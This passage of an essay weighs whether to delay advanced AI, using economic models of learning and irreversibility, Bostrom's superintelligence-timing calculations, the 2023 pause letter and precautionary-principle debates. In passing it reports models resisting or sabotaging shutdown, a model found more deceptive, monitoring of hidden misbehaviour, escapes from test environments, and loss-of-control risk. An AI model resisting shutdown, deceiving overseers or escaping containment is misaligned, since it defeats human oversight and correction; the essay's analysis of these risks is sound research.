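| 45% | adopt none | adopt all | adopt none |

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner slow down but can make a mildly pessimistic one speed up. Gans (2025) concludes in the published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if people can reverse the adoption.

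Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without anyone adopting AI. This is close to what Acemoglu and Lensman assume. If a lab always finds harm when there is any, the planner with a prior of 30% and irreversible adoption should adopt nothing in the first period. Waiting for the lab is worth 0.63. When she had the same beliefs about the danger but could learn only through use, her best plan was to adopt 59%, which was worth 0.28.

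At a prior of 30%, she should wait even if the lab has as little as a 19% chance of finding harm that exists, because adopting AI at once is only slightly better on average than never adopting it. At a prior of 25%, she gives up more by waiting, so the lab needs at least a 56% chance.

Gans doubts that lab studies can detect harms such as misinformation, disruption to schools and the replacement of workers, because these depend on how large numbers of people respond. AI that makes students' work harder to assess may demotivate them at first but give them better ways to learn over several years. A lab study that caught only the first effect could delay a beneficial technology. Conversely, a new social media algorithm could look harmless in a short study but cause harm by changing people's behaviour once everyone uses it. For harms like these, according to Economic Policy's summary, the precautionary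 argument favours early adoption, because it brings both the benefits and the warning signs sooner.

### Both kinds of learning and a speed limit

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, some facts may emerge only with both use and time, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for years. New information can also change the meaning of old information. A minor incident in a small trial may look harmless until a later discovery reveals its cause.

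The firm scaling up the technology can't reverse course, and it may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures a large part of the gains if the technology is good or escapes part of the harm if it is bad.

Their recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps how far the firm may have scaled up the technology. The firm can do as it likes below the cap, with no tax or subsidy. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself, given what she knows now. She can raise the cap faster after good news and hold it where it is after bad news.

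Gans's numbers give a rough idea of how such a cap would depend on the source of information. Take the irreversible case with a prior of 30%, and suppose that harm can show up either through use or in a lab that works independently:

| Chance that the lab finds existing harm | Best level of use in the first period |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 60% or more | 0% |

If neither source has revealed harm by the second period, the cap rises to 100%; otherwise it stays where it is. A regulator who expects to learn more from the lab should set a lower cap today, even if she is no more pessimistic about AI.

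The first of Koh and Sanguanmoo's two theorems is that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive speed limit. A policy's guarantee is the worst result it could produce for society, across all the private information and attitudes to risk a firm might have.

The proof first establishes that no policy can guarantee more than the regulator would get by steering the technology herself, since she can't do better than that when the firm has no private information. It then establishes that the speed limit never does worse. The firm might go slower than the cap allows, but it is more willing to take risks than society is. If it has a reason to hold back, such as private bad news or the prospect of learning more by waiting, society has at least as strong a reason to want it to. In an earlier model, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025, *Robust Technology Regulation*) find that without regulation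 of this kind the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. It shows that, among the policies with the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway through. Other policies can match its guarantee, but they must all include the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net penalty. Some also charge the firm for stopping short of the cap. These charges discourage the firm from stopping when it has bad news, so the regulator would do better to drop them once the technology is under way. Sticking to the policy matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may speed up or stall to influence them.

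"Worst case" here covers everything the firm might know or want, but not every possible level of danger. The firm and the regulator start with the same prior about whether the technology is good, and the regulator uses it to set the cap. If that prior is far too optimistic, the cap will be too high, and the theorems don't protect against this. The theorems also assume that the regulator can measure how far the technology has scaled up and enforce the cap perfectly.

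### Which facts about resistance need a more capable model?

We learn little about resistance to correction just by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, years without a disaster are reassuring because a disaster that was coming would probably have happened by then. But if developers train nothing more capable for 20 years and no loss of control occurs, we still learn very little about a more capable system, because nobody has built one. Waiting might reveal slow effects of the models already in use, such as whether companies that depend on them can still operate without them. Anything more has to come from research, which someone has to fund, so Gans's lab is the better model of what a delay could offer.

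Such research could well teach us much of what we need to know. Theoretical work can show when a system has a reason to resist shutdown, as the off-switch game did when it showed the danger of leaving out something people care about. Engineers can verify a small shutdown module of the kind Carey proposed without knowing what a future model will want. Current models already resist shutdown in some experiments, so researchers can study how this varies with capability and how often monitors catch models that have been told to hide misbehaviour. Experiments like these could be worth waiting for even if they were inconclusive, since in Gans's example a 19% chance of finding harm can justify a delay.

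On the other hand, a capability threshold may separate models that can't escape correction from those that can. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) analyses a similar problem, in which a natural resource suffers irreversible damage if reserves fall below an unknown level. As long as reserves stay above their previous minimum, the people using the resource run no risk of crossing that level but learn nothing new about where it is. They can learn more only by letting reserves fall further, which risks crossing it. If the capability threshold works the same way, running today's models for another two years won't show where it is.

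Good behaviour in a weaker model is also ambiguous. The model may accept correction because it is not disposed to resist, or only because resistance would fail. These explanations are harder to tell apart when the model can detect that it is being tested. Even solid findings may not apply to more capable models, since Gan allows that safety knowledge may lose value as capability advances.

Experience so far gives some support to this side. Koh and Sanguanmoo think continued scaling has taught us a lot about AI's benefits and dangers, which is partly why they consider the 2023 call for a pause premature. OpenAI also couldn't have predicted from GPT-6 Astra's good results that GPT-6.1 Astra would be more deceptive. It had to train the new model to find out.

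But it could find out through internal tests, without releasing the model. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering harm is proportional to use, so 1% of full use gives a 1% chance. That is far too pessimistic for a tendency that testers can look for in a single copy of a model. It is more realistic for facts about society, such as whether a hospital system could still withdraw a model after reorganising its work around it.

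There are therefore at least three kinds of evidence about resistance to correction. Researchers can use existing models to study what causes resistance and how well monitoring works. To learn whether a particular new model is inclined to resist, or can defeat a particular safeguard, they probably need to test that model, though they can keep it under close control. Only wide use will show how hard it is to withdraw a model from an economy. These differences favour stopping for evidence at each stage over one long delay before training.

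Training and internal testing complicate this sequence because they carry risks of their own, as the escapes from closed-off test environments in 2026 showed. A model can therefore do harm before anyone has adopted it. Finishing all the research on present models first also has a drawback. Gan notes that safety research may be more productive later, for example because stronger models can help with it. A long delay at today's level could then yield less than a shorter one later, if the later models are still safe enough to study.

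### When society might not survive the damage

In all three models, damage is finite and a planner or regulator is still in control afterwards. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner returns to the old technology in the sectors that can still switch. Gans's planner stops adopting AI, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator keeps the cap where it is. Loss of control over AI could make these responses impossible.

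Acemoglu and Lensman also subtract damage from output one for one, so enough extra output can make up for any harm. They acknowledge that this may not hold for existential risk, and cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that whether extra output can make up for such a risk depends heavily on how much people dislike risk. If being twice as rich makes people much less than twice as well off, even very fast growth may not compensate for a small chance of losing everything.

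Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption has a more basic problem when applied to loss of control. In their model, a disaster harms only the sectors that use the new technology, so a sector protects itself by waiting. A loss of control would probably harm everyone. Suppose a disaster harms all sectors equally and arrives at the same rate however many adopt. Then every sector should adopt as soon as the new technology is better, because waiting neither prevents the disaster nor limits its effects. To justify caution about loss of control, we have to assume that building or using more capable AI makes it more likely. That is plausible, and Acemoglu and Lensman leave the possibility that early adoption increases risk for later work, but their results don't depend on it and can't support it.

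The value of learning by doing changes even more. Gans's planner benefits from a warning because she can still protect the share of the economy that hasn't adopted AI. If the first clear sign of harm is the loss of control, there is nothing left to protect, and the term containing x(1 − x) disappears from the formula. Partial adoption then loses its special advantage, and a planner who can learn only through use faces the same choice as one who can't learn at all.

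Suppose the damage is 30 instead of 3, with the other numbers unchanged. If the only warning is the loss itself, the planner should adopt everything when her prior is below 3.3% and nothing when it is higher. If a reliable lab can warn her beforehand, she should wait for its result whenever her prior is above 1.8%, then adopt AI if the lab finds it safe. At a prior of 10%, for example, she would never adopt AI without the lab, but with it she has a 90% chance of getting the benefits one period late.

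## Bostrom's case against long delay: are the gains really recoverable?

Step 5 of the argument is that waiting postpones the gains from better AI without destroying them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) could have cured them, a later launch comes too late for them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long humanity should wait before building superintelligence if only people now alive count. He calls this a person-affecting perspective, while an impersonal one also counts future generations. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill her at once, but without it the disease will kill her before long. She can wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom rejects the common comparison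 with Russian roulette because people who decline to build superintelligence are not safe either.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom's simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it.

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. World life expectancy at birth is roughly 73, and the median age is a little over 30.
2. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people live for another 1,400 years on average.
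3. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. The probability of this is x.
4. Launching is therefore worth (1 − x) × 1,400 years per person, and never launching is worth 40. Launching gives the higher average when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This is the dam threshold, g/(g + l), with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. It is high because in the model each person loses only 40 years to extinction.

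The 97% is a break-even point for average life expectancy. At that risk, a person would exchange 40 expected years for a 3% chance of 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying today. A reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* took the figure as an acceptable risk. Bostrom replied that this could be highly misleading because the model leaves out many important factors.

The figure is also sensitive to its inputs. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years count as about 33 years, and 40 years count as about 18, which lowers the break-even risk to 44%.

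The catastrophe in the model is human extinction, which is narrower than loss of control. Bostrom points out that people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher. But survival could also be worse than death, as in the example a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives of permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. The loss would then be larger than the 40 years in the model.

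### How long to wait

In the next model, people can wait for safety research to lower the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Meanwhile, ordinary causes kill people at a constant hazard of 1 in 40 a year. If the launch comes after t years, when the risk has fallen to p(t), average remaining life is

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t)) × 1,400

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the share of people who survive until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it works and by 1,400 years.

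Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. An immediate launch would benefit 80 people in 100 on average. If the launch comes a year later, 2.5 of the 100 die first and the rest have an 82% chance of benefiting, so about 80 still benefit on average. The safety gained from a year's research almost exactly offsets the deaths.

In general, waiting is worthwhile while the risk is above

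(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the hazard of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the hazard after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which research lowers the risk. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the cut-off is 18.6%.

With an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years:

| Wait | Living people who die first | Risk at launch | Living people who benefit, on average | Chance that humanity survives the launch |
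|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 12% | 30% | 62% | 70% |
| 9.4 years | 21% | 19% | 64% | 81% |
| 20 years | 39% | 6% | 57% | 94% |
| 40 years | 63% | 1% | 37% | 99% |

After 9.4 years, further research would still make humanity's survival more likely, but too few of today's people would live to benefit.

Bostrom reports the best wait for many combinations of initial risk and research speed, including these:

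| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

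The longest waits come when research moves at an intermediate speed, because very slow research makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme, and very fast research finishes quickly. The top row is consistent with the argument for caution, which also depends on waiting to bring information or protection. But where nothing improves, Bostrom's answer is to launch at any risk below 97%.

He then adds three refinements. A 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait, because it gives less weight to the distant centuries that a success would bring. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait gets shorter again. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom therefore uses estimates from health economics in which a life twice as long is worth only about 1.7 times as much, which makes the best policy somewhat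 more cautious.

With a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait goes from 9.4 years to 11.3, then 6.7, then 8.4 as Bostrom adds three refinements one at a time. With 1% yearly progress, it goes from no wait to 29 years, back to none, and then to 4.4 years. The short waits can also leave a large risk of extinction, which is 21% at the best launch date with all three refinements and 10% yearly progress.

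### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Safety research may not progress steadily. Until someone builds an AI capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once one exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the capability arrives in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system is finished, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. The first 1.3 years with the finished system remove nearly half of the remaining risk, while the following five remove less than a quarter of what is left. So if the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

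If people can also choose when the capability arrives, the best plan in this scenario is to skip the five years, build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Compared with the default, it raises the risk at launch from 20% to 26%, but on his mortality figures the share of living people who benefit rises from 68% to 72%.

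The burst of progress is an assumption, but a plausible one, since OpenAI discovered that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive only once it had the model to test. The plan also depends on the pause happening. The risk is 50% if people build the system at once and launch it without pausing, and 39% if they take the five years and then fail to pause. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it would lose its lead during a 1.3-year pause unless its competitors also waited.

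Bostrom also assumes that the catastrophe can happen only at launch. He considers a world that becomes more dangerous once the capability exists, and finds that this shortens the best pause, but he does not model a finished system that escapes while researchers are studying it. This omission matters after the escapes from test environments in 2026, because the fast plan creates such a system five years sooner, when less safety research has been done.

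Bostrom also adds safety tests to his model. A system with a risk of 30% fails each test with a probability of 30%, so the tests can identify a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. Even these crude tests improve the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios. They lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years in one scenario and shorten it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. The best policy is then to set the date based on the evidence, as with the dam.

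### What a year of delay costs

These models overstate how many people would die during a short delay. A constant hazard of 1 in 40 means 2.5% of people die every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's 8 billion people. An average of 40 remaining years is compatible with this lower rate because most people die when they are old.

The difference is large enough to change the results. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, a death rate of 0.8% would raise the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The best wait would actually be somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. In the scenario where people skip five years of preparation, the slower plan would now benefit more of them than the faster plan, 76% against 73%. Bostrom also discounts the future and assumes that life after the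 launch is twice as good. Together, these assumptions favour the faster plan because waiting postpones the better life, so the two plans might be about equally good overall.

People of different ages would also disagree about how long to wait, which an average hides. With an initial risk of 50% and 10% yearly progress, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about four months for someone who expects ten more years of life and 14 years for someone who expects 70. He concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. Concern for relatives may make little difference, since grandparents and grandchildren care about each other.

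Whether death makes the gain unrecoverable also depends on other medical progress. If ordinary research greatly slowed ageing, more people could live through a delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the capability exists today and the risk is 50%. If mortality fell at once to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 15 with a lower discount rate. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medicine is. Others suggest cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it worked, people who died during a delay could still benefit. Bostrom agrees that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but notes that longevity research has been slow and that very few people choose cryonics.

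### People who do not exist yet

The mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked by the paper, because Bostrom had long been a leading advocate of reducing the risk of human extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, and calls Bostrom's explicit statement of this limit a "deniability clause". Bostrom can say that he is only working out what one perspective implies, but Häggström holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis now and leaving the other half for later.

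Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts well-being rather than what people want. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient can refuse an operation, and only she dies if it fails. A launch endangers even people who would have refused it, and its failure would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that one can analyse the options without settling who should choose between them. That is true, but it means his optimal dates can't justify a launch by themselves.

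Other examples from Bostrom's readers show how much the model leaves out. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also mean the expected share of people who die, so his simplest model gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, provided the survivors live for 1,400 years. One commenter points out that anyone who cares at all about later generations should prefer the second outcome, since the survivors could have descendants, and yet almost everyone would find that outcome abhorrent.

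Adding future people to the simplest model lowers its break-even risk. Suppose that 100 future people follow each living person, and that each of them lives for 73 years unless a launch goes wrong. A failed launch then destroys another 7,300 years of life for every person now alive, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 16%. With 1,000 future people for each living person, it falls below 2%.

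Bostrom himself made an argument of this kind in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Humanity could support an enormous number of lives if it spread through space. Extinction would lose all of them, while a delay would lose only the first few years of a very long future, though even one year seems a huge loss. If that future would last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses a hundred-millionth of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it on average, which is a million times as much. As Bostrom now summarises the paper, even very long delays can in theory be best from an impersonal perspective if they lower the risk of extinction.

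This doesn't justify waiting forever, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by D. Binder that weighs this background danger against that of the launch. Suppose that other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. With an initial AI risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, humanity is most likely to survive if it waits about 38 years. The best wait was 9.4 years when only living people counted.

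People who care mainly about the living but a little about the future should also wait longer than Bostrom's selfish optimum. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to 6%.

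In the same discussion, Bostrom says he would not argue that the narrow perspective is the correct one, but he defends it as one element of a more plausible overall view. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to counting all possible future people equally. He warns in the preface that judging which timing is best all things considered would require weighing factors outside the paper, and he adds in the conclusion that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

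### When restraint is also hard to undo

Climate economists faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which seems to be a reason to emit less until people know how much harm the gases do. But a country that builds expensive equipment to cut its emissions can't get the money back if the harm turns out to be small. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analysed the tension between these two irreversible commitments. The prospect of better information is a reason to hold back on both emissions and equipment, but building less equipment means emitting more.

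Suppose the equipment costs 10 and has no other use. There is a 40% chance that emissions are harmful, in which case each of two periods of emissions does permanent damage of 14. A government that will never learn more should build now, because doing nothing costs 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 on average. If scientists will settle the question after the first period, the government should wait and build only if emissions are harmful, which costs 0.4 × (14 + 10) = 9.6 on average. The prospect of learning has made it more willing to risk permanent damage. If the damage per period is 20, waiting costs 12 on average and the government should build now.

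The economists Alistair and David Ulph put a conclusion of this kind in the title of a 1994 paper, "Why Irreversibility May Not Require Lower Current Emissions of Greenhouse Gases" (cited in Kolstad 1996, *Uncertainty, Learning, Stock Externalities and Capital Irreversibilities*), and returned to the subject in the *Economic Journal* in 1997. Saphores and Carr found that when uncertainty about the environmental damage is small, the two irreversibilities have opposing effects and there is no simple rule, but that emissions should fall immediately when the uncertainty is large enough.

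Delaying AI is irreversible in one respect, like investing in this equipment, because nobody can bring back the people who die in the meantime. But a government pays for the equipment all at once, whereas the deaths caused by a delay add up day by day and stop when the delay ends. If a government learns after one year that superintelligence is safe, it can end the delay having lost one year's worth of lives rather than forty. The prospect of learning therefore still favours waiting more often for AI than it does for equipment. A delay that people could not easily end, such as a ban that became permanent, would be more like the equipment.

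If both delaying and proceeding can cause irreversible losses, irreversibility alone is not a reason to prefer either. The choice depends on which loss is larger, how likely each one is, and how much waiting changes those probabilities.

### Three kinds of forgone gain

Step 5 treats all the gains from AI alike, but a delay affects them differently. It merely postpones some of them. If a cheaper way of making steel arrives two years late, most of the people who would have benefited lose only those two years of cheaper steel.

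Other gains are lost to the people who die during the delay. At 62 million deaths a year, a two-year delay could deprive up to 124 million people of the chance of a much longer life. This is an upper limit because some of them would have died even after a successful launch, and new treatments would take time to reach everyone. For these people, step 5 is false. Their loss doesn't make the gains unrecoverable for humanity as a whole, but it should be counted as an irreversible harm of waiting.

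A gain can also be lost for everyone if a failed launch causes extinction or a permanent loss of control. Waiting could also lose it, because another catastrophe might come first or, as Bostrom warns, a temporary pause might become permanent.

Even if only living people count and nobody discounts the future, the danger of a launch can outweigh the deaths during a delay. If the launch is delayed by a year, at most about 0.8% of the people now alive lose their chance to benefit. By this measure, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. If the risk is already 1%, research would have to remove most of it within the year.

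## The 2023 pause letter: does the argument prove too much?

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nearly 32,000 people have signed it, including AI researchers and executives. No leading lab paused, and companies have since trained several generations of stronger models without permanently losing control of any.

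An argument proves too much when its reasoning also leads to plainly false conclusions. Critics can object that the argument for caution would have supported holding back GPT-2 and GPT-4 as much as the models of 2026, and perhaps every powerful technology before them.

### What the signatories asked for

Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The pause was to be public, include all the key developers and be verifiable by outsiders. If the labs didn't agree to it quickly, governments were to impose it. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". People could keep using existing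 models, and most AI research could continue.

The letter also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computing power used to create them grew. The letter said that this point had come.

The letter also sets a condition more demanding than a six-month pause, that developers should build powerful AI systems only once people are "confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks will be manageable. Step 7 of the argument for caution says only that developers should go slower than they would if they could undo everything. Under the letter's condition, they should not build a system for as long as nobody knows whether it is safe. But the signatories added that the required confidence should grow with a system's potential effects, so they could consistently have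 set a low bar for a weak system.

### The same advice for GPT-2, GPT-4 and the models of 2026

OpenAI had already held back a model in 2019. It announced GPT-2 that February but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

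OpenAI was worried about misuse of GPT-2, but the argument about loss of control also applies to it. A more capable successor would follow instructions better, but it would also be slightly better at resisting correction. Nobody knew which effect would outweigh the other in the long run, loss of control would be permanent, and the gains could wait. By this reasoning, OpenAI should have gone slower. The same argument applies to GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, because it depends only on the direction of each effect, which is the same for a model that writes passable paragraphs and one that breaks into computers.

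The advice differs once we put in sizes. Suppose, as in one version of the dam calculation, that a good model brings a gain of 10 a year and a bad one a loss of 100 a year, forever, and that each year counts for about 5% less than the one before. Waiting one year reveals which kind of model it is. The probabilities here are invented:

| Model | Chance that it is bad | Average loss avoided by waiting | Average gain given up by waiting | Better choice |
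|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 10 | release |
| GPT-4 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 | 10 | release |
| A 2026 model | 1 in 50 | 42 | 9.8 | wait |

Irreversibility counts against releasing the model in all three cases, as step 7 says it should, but it carries almost no weight for GPT-2. Because the weight varies, it is a problem that the argument always counts against release only when people treat that as enough to settle the decision.

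Koh and Sanguanmoo judged in June 2026 that the letter now seems premature. Their reasons are that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that continued scaling has taught people a great deal about what AI can do and how it can go wrong. They allow that we may still be some distance from needing any policy.

### Would it have stopped the industrial revolution?

In an online discussion about delaying AI, one participant argued that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible, so it is worth taking more time to think before training the most powerful systems. They thought raising the chance of an excellent future by 2% mattered far more than reaching it ten years earlier. Another participant replied that every action is irreversible in some sense, and that large changes are just harder to reverse than small ones. If so, the argument amounts to a rule that we should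 delay all large changes, and people who followed this rule would have delayed the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress.

The first participant answered that people in the eighteenth century couldn't have used the extra time, and that delay might have been right if they could. The fact that industrialization went well doesn't show that caution would have been a mistake beforehand. This seems correct, and it makes the argument depend mainly on step 6. Burning coal did do lasting damage to the climate, but waiting twenty years in 1760 would hardly have revealed this to anyone. With nothing to learn and no protection to build, a delay would only have kept people poor for longer.

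The claim that everything is irreversible also needs an answer. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) accepts that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way. He contrasts this with the economists' sense, in which irreversibility matters because it removes options people may later want. Opening a factory in 1780 was irreversible in the first sense but not the second, because the owner could still close it.

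The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a more formal way to limit the argument in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore applies it only when four conditions hold:

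- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic possibilities.

The industrial revolution fails at least the second condition, because its gains mattered a great deal to people who were often hungry. It probably also fails the fourth, because nobody in 1760 could have described a credible way for steam engines to cause a global catastrophe.

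AI does better on three of the four. Redwood Research calls its own estimates of takeover risk very uncertain, and almost anyone would find a permanent loss of control unacceptable. People disagree more about whether it is a realistic possibility, but the worry no longer comes from theory alone, because some models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in experiments.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy 30-year-old may care little about getting better AI six months later, but someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal, as Bostrom's case against long delay showed. The condition also assumes that the cautious option guarantees something acceptable. A six-month pause gives up little, but it guarantees nothing because the danger returns when training resumes. A permanent ban might come closer to a guarantee, but it would forfeit nearly all the gains.

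This matters more than it may seem, because maximin can recommend against a precaution that might fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which people can treat a dying lake with a chemical that may not work and that harms the animals drinking from it. In the worst case, the lake dies and the animals suffer too, so maximin advises against the treatment. A pause has the same structure. Suppose it costs 5, and a catastrophe costs 1,000:

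| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous and the pause fixes it | AI is dangerous and the pause doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | −5 | −5 | −1,005 |
| No pause | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome with a pause is −1,005 and without one −1,000, so maximin favours carrying on. Another rule, minimax regret, compares how much worse off each choice could leave people than the best choice would have. Pausing can leave them at most 5 worse off, and not pausing up to 995, so this rule favours the pause. It also favours a pause before GPT-2, because it ignores how unlikely the scenario in the middle column is. A rule that ignores probabilities will either reject useful precautions or require them everywhere.

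The philosopher Steel objects to Gardiner's conditions for a different reason in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He reads them as covering only precautions that have almost no downside and are certain to work. Almost every decision rule recommends such precautions, so the restricted principle doesn't help with hard cases like delaying AI, where caution has serious downsides and may fail.

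### When the precaution might be the catastrophe

A second objection is that the argument rules out its own remedy, because precautions might also lead to catastrophe. The philosopher Neil Manson made this objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that Manson's objection has the same form as a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended Christian belief because unbelievers might suffer forever. But for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves, so the possibility of eternal suffering counts equally against believing.

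Such a case is easy to construct for AI. A pause might let a reckless developer take the lead, or prevent a discovery that would have stopped a pandemic. If the mere possibility of such harm is enough to rule out an action, it rules out both pausing and not pausing.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) makes a similar case from ordinary regulation, where precautions often do real harm. A government that demands long trials before approving a drug protects people from bad drugs, but some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

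His most detailed example is a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water. The stricter limit might have saved as few as six lives a year or more than 100, and would have cost over $200 million. But making people poorer also harms their health. On the least favourable estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the rule might have killed nearly 30 people a year. Someone who forbids every possible risk to life would have to forbid both the old limit and the new one.

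Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, applies this criticism to AI and concludes that the precautionary principle is of little help. It argues that too few facts are agreed on for anyone to judge whether suffering AI's harms would be worse than giving up its benefits. That is fair if the choice is between having advanced AI forever and never having it. But people who wait a year give up only a year of benefits, and they can weigh that loss against the harms without knowing the value of everything AI will ever do.

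Steel gives the best general reply to the charge of paralysis, after rejecting several others. One common reply he rejects is to require a minimum amount of evidence before a danger counts. He points out that this fails whenever the evidence that the precaution is harmful also meets the minimum. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection would then ignore the resistant bacteria the drugs may produce, and Steel sees no justification for leaving out a serious side effect.

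He instead requires precautions to be proportional, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also count against it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method as first deciding what level of safety to aim for, then looking for the weakest standard of evidence at which the principle still produces consistent recommendations.

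For AI, "mere possibility" is too weak a standard, as Manson showed. Suppose we require evidence of a specific way in which an action could lead to permanent catastrophe. For training much more capable models, there is some evidence of this kind, such as models that have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms and escaped from test environments. How a precaution fares depends on its design:

- A pause of six months that includes all the leading developers passes, as far as anyone can tell. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that it would lead to a permanent catastrophe.
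- A pause by the most careful developer alone is doubtful, since a less careful rival may overtake it and build the dangerous system first.
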